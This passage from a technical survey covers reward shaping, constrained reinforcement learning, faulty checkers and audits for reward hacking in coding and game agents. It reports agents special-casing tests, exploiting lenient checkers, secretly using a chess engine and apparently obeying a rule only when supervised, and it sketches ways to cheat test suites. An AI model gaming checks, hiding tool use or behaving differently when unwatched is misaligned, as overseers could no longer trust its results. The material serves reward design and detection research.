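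Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of payment that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that represents how much progress it reflects. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

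If the final potential is 0, the extra reward adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so it can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other extra reward of this kind may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the potentials are 0 for Start, 0.2 for Reproduced, 0.3 for Edited, 0.6 for Tested and 0 for Ended. An agent that reaches Tested has earned 0.6. Editing again subtracts 0.3, and passing the tests again adds it back, so the loop gains nothing. Submitting adds 1 and subtracts the earlier 0.6, for a total of 1.

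*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the potential has to be 0 at the end of a finite-length episode. Otherwise the agent could stop after testing and keep the 0.6 without submitting anything.

Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials from the reward machine, so the designer doesn't have to invent them. Each stage's potential is what that stage is worth if every move goes well. With a discount of 0.9, the four stages are worth 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Moving forward then earns no extra reward, but each step spent at Start reduces the reward by 0.07.

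The guarantee is that shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that policy is an exploit. An agent that earns the full outcome reward by hardcoding the answers will still earn it after shaping.

GRPO gives each whole rollout a single score. When $\gamma$ is 1, shaping in its exact form adds the same total to every rollout of a task, and GRPO removes that total when it subtracts the group average. Shaping therefore has no effect on training unless the method gives each step its own credit.

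### SWE-MILE

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) applied the idea to coding agents, with separate credit for each step. It uses two potentials.

The *navigation potential* measures how much of the relevant code the agent has seen. Each relevant file, usually one that the reference repair changes, counts 0.2 if its path has appeared in search results and 1 if its contents have appeared in the agent's context. The potential is the average of these values. Failing to open a file earns nothing, and neither does reopening one. If the agent uses shell commands, a program checks what their output displayed.

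The *verification potential* measures the state of the tests:

$$\Phi^{\text{veri}} = p - 0.1 \times \mathbf{1}[b > 0] - 0.5\,b$$

Here $p$ is the share of initially failing tests that the agent has fixed, and $b$ is the share of initially passing tests that it has broken. To calculate $p$ and $b$ during the attempt, the system repeats each edit in a second copy of the repository and runs the tests there in parallel. This adds only about 2 seconds to an attempt that takes more than 5 minutes.

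The total potential is 0.05 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, and the agent earns the change in this total at each step. Opening one of two relevant files earns 0.025. An edit that fixes half of the failing tests earns 0.1, or 0.078 if it also breaks 2% of the others. Earlier steps also receive a smaller share of each later change, because a good edit often depends on a good search.

Training adds this credit to an outcome advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other attempts in its group. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, every step in a failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.067. The credit for an edit that fixes half the tests raises that step's total to about +0.03, so training makes the edit more likely even though the attempt failed. If four attempts succeed, the outcome advantage is −0.27 and the total for the same edit stays negative.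 Unlike VeriGate, SWE-MILE skips groups in which every attempt fails.

Ng's guarantee doesn't apply to this design. The final potential isn't 0, so a failed attempt keeps the credit for its progress. Passing a share back to earlier steps also prevents exact cancellation. If the agent breaks a test and repairs it on the next step, the share passed back from the repair offsets 18% of the penalty for breaking it.

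Cui and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 1,952 bug-fixing tasks. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on the 731 public tasks of the harder SWE-bench Pro, with four attempts at each task:

| Training | Solved, Verified | Turns, Verified | Solved, Pro | Turns, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% | 111.6 |
| Gated Reward Accumulation | 57.9% | 107.4 | 34.1% | 114.1 |
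| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |
| SWE-MILE, no navigation potential | 62.0% | 87.3 | 38.0% | 87.8 |
| SWE-MILE, no verification potential | 60.7% | 96.4 | 35.8% | 95.7 |
| SWE-MILE, neither potential | 59.4% | 115.5 | 34.7% | 115.6 |

The two potentials together added 4.4 points on one benchmark and 4.6 on the other, and the agent needed about 30% fewer turns. Most of the gain came from the tests. Removing the credit for files seen lowered the score by less than 2 points on either benchmark.

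Gated Reward Accumulation, the method that Sun and colleagues used on their small coding model, did about as well as plain GRPO. Its extra rewards depend on which commands the agent issues, not on what those commands achieve. Cui and colleagues had to rebuild the method from its description and changed its advantage calculation to match their own.

SWE-MILE also outperformed GRPO in training a 35-billion-parameter model to write whole repositories from a specification. The model's score on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 25.7 to 33.1 with SWE-MILE and to 28.0 with GRPO. Checkpoints were evaluated every five training steps and only the best score for each method was reported, so all the reported scores may be slightly high.

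Cui and colleagues argue that using changes in potential prevents reward hacking, but their experiments measure solved tasks and length, not exploitation. The formulas leave room for exploitation. An agent that opens every file in the repository gets the full navigation credit, because opening irrelevant files carries no penalty and having a file in context doesn't mean that the agent used it. Code that special-cases the tests raises the verification potential as much as a real repair does. If the agent edits a protected test file, the system rejects the edit, restores the file and penalises the step, without relying on the potentials.

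## What happens when the constraint is specified wrongly

Gates, budgets and blocks all enforce the condition the designer wrote, which may not be the one the designer needed. The condition can omit a way of cheating, be satisfied by an agent that does nothing, depend on an ambiguous word, or rely on a checker that makes mistakes.

### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents an environment small enough to work out exactly what a constraint guarantees. A simulated robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. The proxy reward is the increase in that count, and the true objective is the number of patches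 that reach the bin.

The sensor count goes up by 1 whether the robot covers a patch or picks it up. Osei therefore adds a cost of 1 for each patch the robot covers, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each patch the robot deals with then has one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
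| Picked up but never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same holds for the episode's totals:

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}$$

If the designer caps the cost at $K$, for example by ending the episode or blocking further covering, the true reward is at least the proxy minus $K$. A robot that raises the sensor count by 4 under a cap of 1 must have delivered at least 3 patches. This bound holds in every episode, which a budget on average cost does not guarantee.

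Osei derived the cap's guarantee but did not train an agent with a cap. The trained agent had a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead:

| Final policy | Sensor count | Patches covered | Patches delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Trained with the penalty | 23 | 0 | 2 |

These results are weak evidence for the penalty itself. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's results moved back towards those of the unpenalised agent even though the penalty was still in place. Osei also used a single layout for all training and testing.

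The penalised agent's final run had a cost of 1 and no covering, so it must have ended the episode with a patch it never delivered. This contradicts Osei's conclusion that the agent neither hid nor abandoned dirt. Discounting may be part of the reason. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 or more steps after the pickup is discounted to less than the reward of 1 for the pickup. The agent's network also doesn't take the time as an input, so it can't detect when the episode is about to end.

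### What a missing route does to the guarantee

Suppose Osei had forgotten the cost for undelivered dirt. The robot can carry only one patch, so at most one would escape the count, and the guarantee would weaken by 1. Suppose instead that the robot can push dirt into a gap in the floor, where the sensor can't detect it, and that nobody gave this a cost. The robot can then push all four patches into the gap. The table shows the worst case when the sensor count rises by 4 and the cap is zero.

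| What the cost includes | Lowest possible true reward |
|---|---|
| Every way of hiding or abandoning dirt | 4 |
| Everything except undelivered dirt | 3 |
| Everything except the gap in the floor | 0 |

Both faulty versions omit one route. The agent's possible gain from the omitted route is limited to one patch in one version and unlimited in the other.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI alignment, argues that designers should expect agents to find ways around a constraint. When a designer bans a bad behaviour that scored well, the next-best option is often a similar behaviour that barely avoids the ban. The article gives three preconditions for this: the agent searches for whatever achieves the result, the environment is too complicated for anyone to list all the similar behaviours, and the designer has no exact definition of success. Noughts and crosses, by contrast, is simple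 enough that a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square works like it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* applies the argument to patches that tell an agent to maximise its reward subject to a list of constraints.

Each square in Osei's grid has four possible states and the robot has six actions, so Osei could list every outcome. A code repository allows many more outcomes. A coding agent that is forbidden to edit the test files could still edit the configuration that selects which tests run, replace the function that compares outputs, or write code that recognises the test inputs.

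*Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not. If the coding agent may change only the files in one source folder, changing the configuration is forbidden even if nobody thought to ban it. But the agent can still add code to that folder that recognises the test inputs, and a genuine repair that needs a configuration change now fails the constraint. A list of permissions blocks unforeseen exploits better than a list of bans, but it produces more false fails.

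### Conditions that an idle agent meets

Osei's guarantee also does not prevent idleness. A robot that never moves has a proxy reward of 0 and a cost of 0, so the guarantee ensures only that its true reward is at least 0.

A faulty checker can even pass an agent that does nothing. Such agents pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench because its checker accepts empty responses, according to *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026). A judging model can make the same error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed. In most of the collapsed runs, the model ended up submitting empty answers, which the judge accepted.

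Rana and Ivanov's system, Anchor, generates business tasks along with the program that scores them. They used it to build ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and invoices. The score is out of 100:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent fails an activity check} \\ 0.25\,c & \text{if it breaks any constraint} \\ 0.25\,c + 0.60\,o + 0.15\,h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

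Here $c$ is the percentage of constraint checks that the agent's work passes, $o$ measures how close its plan is to the best possible one, and $h$ is the percentage of record-keeping checks it passes. A plan that breaks one constraint in fifty scores 24.5, however cheap it is.

Two kinds of task need the activity check in the top line. In one, the agent has to decide which customer orders to reject. Several checks require that a rejected order stay unconfirmed or without an invoice, which is already true before the agent starts. In the other, the agent has to repair a plan with as few changes as possible after a supplier cancels or a production line fails, and an agent that does nothing makes the fewest changes. Rana and Ivanov therefore set the score to zero if the agent left every relevant order untouched, or if the broken plan is still in place.

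Checks that begin with "every" cause a similar problem. "Every purchase order uses the supplier's listed price" is true if there are no purchase orders. ERP-Bench lets a check return "not applicable" and counts only the checks that apply. An idle agent scored 0 on all 300 tasks, and replaying the known best solution scored 100 on all of them, so the rules against idleness didn't reject correct work.

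They also blocked one way to fake a cheap plan. An agent can type any price into a purchase order, so the scoring program calculates spending from the supplier's price list and marks a constraint as failed if the typed price differs. In 16,159 trials, no agent met every constraint and also beat the best possible plan. Doing both would have revealed a flaw in the scoring.

Anchor generates the instructions, the starting data, the reference solution and the scoring program from one formal specification, so that they can't contradict each other. Rana and Ivanov concede that the specification can omit a business rule. The rule would then be missing from all four, but an agent that does nothing would still score 0 and the reference solution would still score 100, so these scores wouldn't reveal the omission.

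An activity check works best when it requires the agent's work to have an effect. A coding agent that must change at least one line of code can satisfy the check by adding a comment. Requiring at least one failing test to pass means the agent has to change how the program behaves, though perhaps not fix the bug properly.

### A chess player's "own ability"

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, November 2026) shows how much can depend on a phrase. Hoang told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test measured "your ability to play chess" against a strong program, and that only a win would score. The chess engine Stockfish was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed in its final output that it had used the engine.

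Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a definition explaining that decisions should come from the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the definition, didn't use the engine in any of five games, and lost them all. To find a shorter fix, Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each and ran the best five ten more times. Three of those five were linked definitions that mentioned only reasoning, and they had the same result.

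| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| A definition that mentions only reasoning | 0 of 10 |
| A definition reading "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

None of these versions forbids the engine. Hoang reasonably argues that Astra may have counted its tools as part of its ability, so the original result doesn't show that it knowingly broke a rule. The samples are small, and a model that used the engine 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of avoiding it in five straight games. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 20 games in 20 and 1 in 10.

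Hoang changed only the prompt. Every version scored a win as 1 and anything else as 0, so using the engine remained the best way to score, but Astra gave it up and lost. The experiment therefore measures how a trained model interprets an instruction. It gives no evidence that better wording would protect a training reward. If Hoang had trained Astra on that score, every win with the engine would have made Astra more likely to use it again, regardless of the prompt's wording.

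The designer has to decide what the checker looks for before putting the rule into the reward. A narrow rule such as "no chess engine ran" is easy to check, but it would wrongly pass an agent that wrote its own search program in Python and used it to choose moves. A broader rule such as "the agent used only its own reasoning" would exclude the search program, but it leaves unclear whether the agent may use a chess library to list its legal moves, so the checker could wrongly fail an agent for doing that.

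Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objects that trying many phrasings until one works is possible only in a test. Someone who gives an agent a real task needs to know in advance that it will do what they mean, not something they failed to forbid.

### How often a cheat has to get past the checker

Even a complete and clearly worded condition depends on its checker. Suppose honest work succeeds with probability $p$, success pays 1 and honest failure pays 0. A cheat gets past the checker with probability $f$ and also pays 1, while a cheat that the checker catches loses $P$. Cheating then earns $f - (1-f)P$ on average, compared with $p$ for honest work, so cheating pays when

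$$f > \frac{p + P}{1 + P}$$

A gate that only reduces the reward to zero has $P = 0$, so cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work whenever $f$ is greater than $p$. If $f$ is 18%, roughly the rate at which Huawei's judge passed criteria that adversarial responses failed, and the agent solves the task honestly 10% of the time, the average reward is 0.18 for cheating and 0.10 for honest work. Cheating is therefore the better policy even though the gate catches 82% of cheats.

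A penalty greater than $(f-p)/(1-f)$ makes honest work better again. In this example that is 0.08/0.82, or about 0.1. Other values of $p$ and $f$ require these penalties:

| Honest success rate | Cheat passes 18% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | None | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.98 | 8.9 |

When the honest success rate and the false-pass rate are both 50%, honest work and cheating earn the same average reward without a penalty, so any penalty is enough to deter cheating. If the false-pass rate $f$ is 18%, the reward of −0.1 suggested earlier for a coding agent that edits test files would barely deter cheating on a task the agent solves honestly 10% of the time, and would fail on harder tasks. A penalty above $f/(1-f)$, or 0.22 in this case, works however hard the task is, because cheating then loses reward on average.

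Using one value of $f$ for all tasks can be misleading, though. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified that got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. These are shares of tasks, so the same cheat may pass almost every time on a task with weak tests and almost never on the others. A penalty based on the average would then do little to deter cheating on the tasks where it is easiest.

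Larger penalties also make false fails more expensive. Suppose the checker wrongly flags an honest attempt with probability $q$, whether or not the attempt succeeded, and the agent then loses $P$. Honest work earns $(1-q)p - qP$ on average, while an agent that does nothing earns 0. For a $p$ of 10% and an $f$ of 18%:

| False-fail rate | Penalty needed to deter cheating | Penalty at which idling beats honest work |
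|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | Never |
| 5% | 0.11 | 1.90 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 0.15 |

In the last row no penalty works, since any that is large enough to deter cheating makes the agent prefer to do nothing. In general, a suitable penalty exists only if

$$\frac{f}{1-f} \cdot \frac{q}{1-q} < p$$

On a task that the agent solves 1% of the time, the checker in this example must wrongly flag no more than about 4% of honest attempts. If it flags more than that, the designer has to improve the checker or leave the task out until the agent solves it more often.

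### Errors that an agent can learn to cause

Here $f$ is the rate at which the checker passes deliberate cheats. As with Huawei's checkers, the error rate on ordinary work is a poor estimate of $f$. Training also changes what the checker has to judge.

Random errors do relatively little harm. Gupta and Joshi explain that if a checker passes wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and fails right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, regardless of the answers' content, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. As long as this difference is positive, training usually slows down but still moves in the right direction. In one experiment they cite, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions only lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test from 75.85% to 72.02%. However, a different model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

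*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies checker errors that a model can trigger. The researchers trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. With an accurate checker, the model got 85.6% of answers right. When the word was "Certainly", it reached 64.3%, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6%.

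When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model put it before its usual working, and learning stalled once nearly every answer earned the reward. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, so training replaced the arithmetic with guessing. The model did not adopt a trigger word that worked only half the time. This fits the inequality above, since a model that can get most sums right has little to gain from a 50% chance of passing.

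False fails, in which the checker rejects a correct answer, mostly delayed learning. When the checker did this to answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format. Egashira and colleagues also found that the error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, because a model can collapse even if it rarely triggers the error at first.

Checking only half of a requirement can be just as harmful. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. The model had to cite the features of the request that decided the outcome, such as the user's role. The policies were simple enough for a program to calculate exactly which features mattered, so the researchers knew the true score of every answer.

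One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing more features can never make the set less sufficient, so the model padded its answers with features it didn't need. One explanation cited eight features when three decided the outcome. The score from this checker reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871. The lenient checker did some damage in all ten repeat runs. The amount varied, but it exceeded two standard errors in seven of them.

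Arunkumar and colleagues also measured the effect of leaving one of a policy's eight rules out of the checker's copy. The omission changed the decision on between 2.3% and 10.1% of the 124,416 possible requests, depending on the rule. Nobody could have found these mistakes without the complete policy to compare against.

Training logs don't reveal such errors either. Suppose the share of answers that the checker accepts rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. Correct answers then fall from 45% to 42%, but the log shows only the rise in accepted answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the log would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. It also proves that no adjustment based on the log alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking correct ones. Both results assume that the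 checker's verdicts are the only information about correctness, so they don't apply when a person independently judges some of the accepted answers.

### Whether a gated reward can be unhackable

A designer might hope to find a proxy reward that is safe to maximise even though it isn't identical to the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost never possible. They call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, raises the average return from one and lowers the average return from the other:

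$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the two rewards are hackable, because the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both of the other rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, no change to that set can raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

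That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its proxy reward is 0.5 and its true reward is 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies with "volume", meaning the set includes some policy along with every small adjustment to that policy's probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank all the policies identically. This is because a policy's average return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other.

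The theorem also applies to a gate if the state records whether the agent has broken the rule, as it records the stage of a reward machine. The state must record this because the theorem covers finite environments in which the reward depends on the current state and action, and a gate may depend on something the agent did much earlier.

A gate with a complete condition and a perfect checker can be unhackable, because it may rank policies exactly as the true objective does. If the checker passes 18% of violations, the gate no longer ranks them that way. An agent that solves half its tasks honestly and fails the rest earns 0.5 per task on average, while an agent that solves 40% honestly and cheats on the rest earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.18, or 0.508, so the agent that solves fewer tasks honestly earns more.

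The definition is very strict, however. Suppose the true objective values cheating and honest failure equally, at 0. A penalty large enough to make cheating lose reward then makes the pair of true and proxy rewards hackable, because the proxy ranks cheating below failure, though few designers would mind that ranking. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking.

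Constraints can also restrict which policies the agent may use. The theorem still applies if the budget allows some violations, because the set of permitted policies has volume. Banning an action outright leaves a smaller environment, and the theorem applies to the choices that remain. Skalse and colleagues also prove that considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help.

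A restriction succeeds if it removes every policy on which the two rewards disagree. In Osei's grid, a cap of zero on the cost does this, because the proxy then equals the true reward for every remaining policy. With a cap of 1, the rewards are hackable again:

| Policy | Average proxy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers two patches and covers none | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Covers one patch, and delivers one or two with equal chance | 2.5 | 1.5 |

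But the identity still means the true reward can't fall more than 1 below the proxy. For a designer who can tolerate a small loss, that limit is more useful than knowing whether the pair is technically hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, with a minor extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies. However, the designer's own proxy may not be one of them, and a language model that samples its words can follow infinitely many policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward. It proves that the repaired reward is unhackable on that pair, because the best policy for that reward does at least as well on the true objective as the reference.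 This guarantee is much weaker than the general one, but it covers the comparison that matters most when deciding whether to use the new policy.

### Whether closing the known exploits is worth it

The theorem supports Singha's objection that an agent can obey every constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. Unless the constraints remove every disagreement between the proxy and the true objective, some exploit remains possible. Singha instead proposes reducing the reward wherever several value estimates disagree or human raters disagree. This assumes that rewards are wrong mainly where such disagreement is high. An exploit that the agent has used thousands of times, and that fools every rater, would cause little disagreement.

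Constraints remove exploits the designer already knows about, and how much that helps depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, and three exploits earn 1.0, 0.95 and 0.4. Closing only the first helps very little, because the agent can switch to the second. Closing the first two makes honest work the best policy, even with the third still open. The designer therefore needs to find only the exploits that earn more reward than honest work.

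The defence therefore depends partly on how often the agent succeeds honestly. If better training or easier tasks raise the average for honest work from 0.5 to 0.97, only the first exploit still earns more than honest work. On a task that the agent can't do at all, any exploit that occasionally works earns more than trying honestly, so even a minor omission in the constraint matters.

Blocking one exploit can also make matters worse if the agent switches to another that is harder to detect. Comparing the files before and after an attempt is enough to reveal an edited test file. If the designer blocks such edits, the agent may instead learn to write source code that recognises the test inputs. The rate of edited test files then falls to zero and the tests still pass, so someone has to read the code to notice the cheating.

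## Finding missing constraints and testing whether the gate holds

Nobody can read every rollout of a large training run, so the designer needs a way to tell when the agent has found a new exploit and which rollouts to read first. The most useful warning sign is a growing difference between the reward and a measurement that isn't used in training.

### The audit, step by step

Suppose the coding agent trains behind a gate that withholds all reward for edited test files. The designer keeps back a second set of tests for each of 200 tasks, which the agent never sees and the reward never uses. These figures are invented:

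| Share of rollouts | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the gate | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Pass the visible tests | 30% | 55% | 80% |
| Pass the hidden tests | 27% | 45% | 41% |

1. Measure something outside the reward. The visible pass rate keeps rising, but the hidden one stops rising after step 200. With 200 tasks, the drop from 45% to 41% could be chance. The difference between the two pass rates, which grows from 3 points to 39, could not.
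2. Log each part of the reward separately, along with the gate's pass rate. The total reward of Verma's search agent rose while its accuracy fell. The gate's pass rate isn't enough either, because 99% fits an agent that has stopped cheating as well as one that has found a cheat the gate doesn't cover.
3. Read high-scoring rollouts, starting with those on which the measurements disagree. At step 400, at least 39 of every 80 rollouts that pass the visible tests fail the hidden ones. Some of these will be honest but incomplete repairs. If 60 randomly chosen high-scoring rollouts contain no exploit, the exploit rate among high scorers is probably below 5%.
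4. Attack the checker. Write deliberate cheats of several kinds and have another model search for more. If none of $n$ varied attempts gets through, the false-pass rate for such attempts is probably below $3/n$, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 attempts. Submit unusual but honest repairs too, to find false fails.
5. Repair the fault, then rescore the saved rollouts. The known exploits should now fail and the known honest repairs should still pass. Sometimes the fault is in the environment and not the condition. Anthropic, in an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behavior.
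6. Retrain from a checkpoint saved before the exploit appeared. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes exploits as general skills, which can transfer to new tasks and help a model find further exploits faster. Penalising detected exploits can also teach an agent to conceal them.
7. Test again on new tasks. If the designer tries ten equally good repairs on the same 200 tasks and keeps the one with the best hidden score, that score will be about 5 points too high on average.

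The last step is easy to get wrong. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can accidentally put training pressure on a measurement in many ways. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) For example, the training tasks may resemble the test tasks because the same process generated both.

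### A boat race with a hidden score

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studies the first step with little compute. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small test environments that DeepMind published in 2017, for language models. The agent receives a map made of text characters and chooses one move at a time, up to 50. In five of the environments, the *observed reward* differs from a *hidden score* that measures what the designer wanted.

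One of these, Boat Race, resembles CoastRunners. The boat should go clockwise around a ring of tiles, and it earns observed reward for entering certain arrow tiles in the right direction. Çağatan and Zhao tested four large models without further training, then used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Agent | Observed reward | Hidden score | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
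| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no further training | 24.1 | 48.4 | Completes laps |
| GPT-5-mini, no further training | 9.4 | 12.7 | Gets stuck between two tiles |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B, after GRPO | About 22 | Near 0 | Steps back and forth over one arrow tile |

Before training, the Qwen2.5 models scored close to the minimum in all four training environments, with no comparable gap between the two scores. Training on the observed reward therefore created the gap.

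The trained models earned almost as much observed reward as the model that raced properly, so a designer who logged only that reward could not tell them apart. Under the original rules, entering an arrow tile clockwise adds 3 to the reward and every move subtracts 1. The track has eight tiles, four of them with arrows, so a lap earns 12 − 8 = 4 over eight moves. Stepping back and forth earns 3 − 2 = 1 over two moves, so both strategies earn 25 over 50 moves.

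Çağatan and Zhao attribute the exploit to poor exploration, since the models find the nearest reward immediately and never try a full lap. Poor exploration may be how the exploit starts, but if Çağatan and Zhao kept the original rewards, better exploration couldn't have fixed it, because the agent would gain nothing by switching to laps.

They tried several remedies across the environments, including separate credit for each step, prompts that encourage exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for varied output. None closed the gap, and none changed which actions are rewarded. A gate could do that by rewarding the boat for entering an arrow tile only if it has entered the previous arrow tile since it was last rewarded for this one. Laps would still earn 25, while stepping back and forth would earn 3 only once and end at −47.

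### Why the size of the gap isn't enough

In another environment, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Under the original rules, crossing it costs 30 points of observed reward if a supervisor is present, which is the case in half of the episodes. The hidden score deducts 30 either way. After training, the two larger models reached these approximate scores:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score | Gap |
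|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, two of three runs | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 14B | 40 | 25 | 15 |

An agent that always takes the shortcut loses an average of 15 points of observed reward and 30 points of hidden score per episode. An agent that takes it only when the supervisor is absent loses no observed reward and an average of 15 points of hidden score. The gap between observed reward and hidden score is 15 points under both policies. The 7B model's scores fit the first policy and the 14B model's scores fit the second, which suggests that the larger model learned to obey the rule only under supervision. Splitting the scores by whether the supervisor was present would test this.

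A good hidden score can also be misleading. In an environment that tests whether an agent accepts interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41.3, about the highest possible. Its transcripts show that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

The results for models without further training need more caution because the prompts didn't state the goal, so some of the apparent exploitation may be uncertainty about the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, more than halfway to the Thinking model's 48.4. The training results are stronger evidence because they show that optimising the reward created a gap between reward and hidden score in models that had none before.

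### Inferring constraints from an expert

The arrow-tile gate works only if someone thinks to add it. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) try to infer such rules from demonstrations by an expert who already obeys them.

A competent expert who passes up an easy reward probably has a reason. In the test track LapGridWorld, the agent gets a reward of 3 each time it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. An agent trained on this reward steps back and forth over one such tile and collects more reward than the expert, who drives around the track.

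The method assumes that the expert chooses a route $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\zeta(\tau)}{Z}$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the route's reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the expert prefers high rewards, and $\zeta(\tau)$ is 1 if the route obeys the constraints and 0 if it doesn't. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two routes, a lap that earns 9 and a back-and-forth route that earns 18, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If both are allowed, the expert should choose the lap only about 1% of the time, so ten demonstrations that are all laps would be almost impossible. If the back-and-forth route is forbidden, the formula predicts that all ten will be laps.

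A real environment has too many routes to list, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network to estimate $\zeta$ for each combination of state and action. Training repeats two steps:

- The agent learns to maximise its reward while avoiding what the network currently forbids, with a multiplier that enforces the limit.
- The network raises $\zeta$ for what the expert did and lowers it for what the agent did. An extra term discourages it from forbidding more than it needs to.

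On the track, the agent reached the expert's performance. A standard imitation method that Anwar and colleagues adapted for comparison did too, so this test alone doesn't favour their approach.

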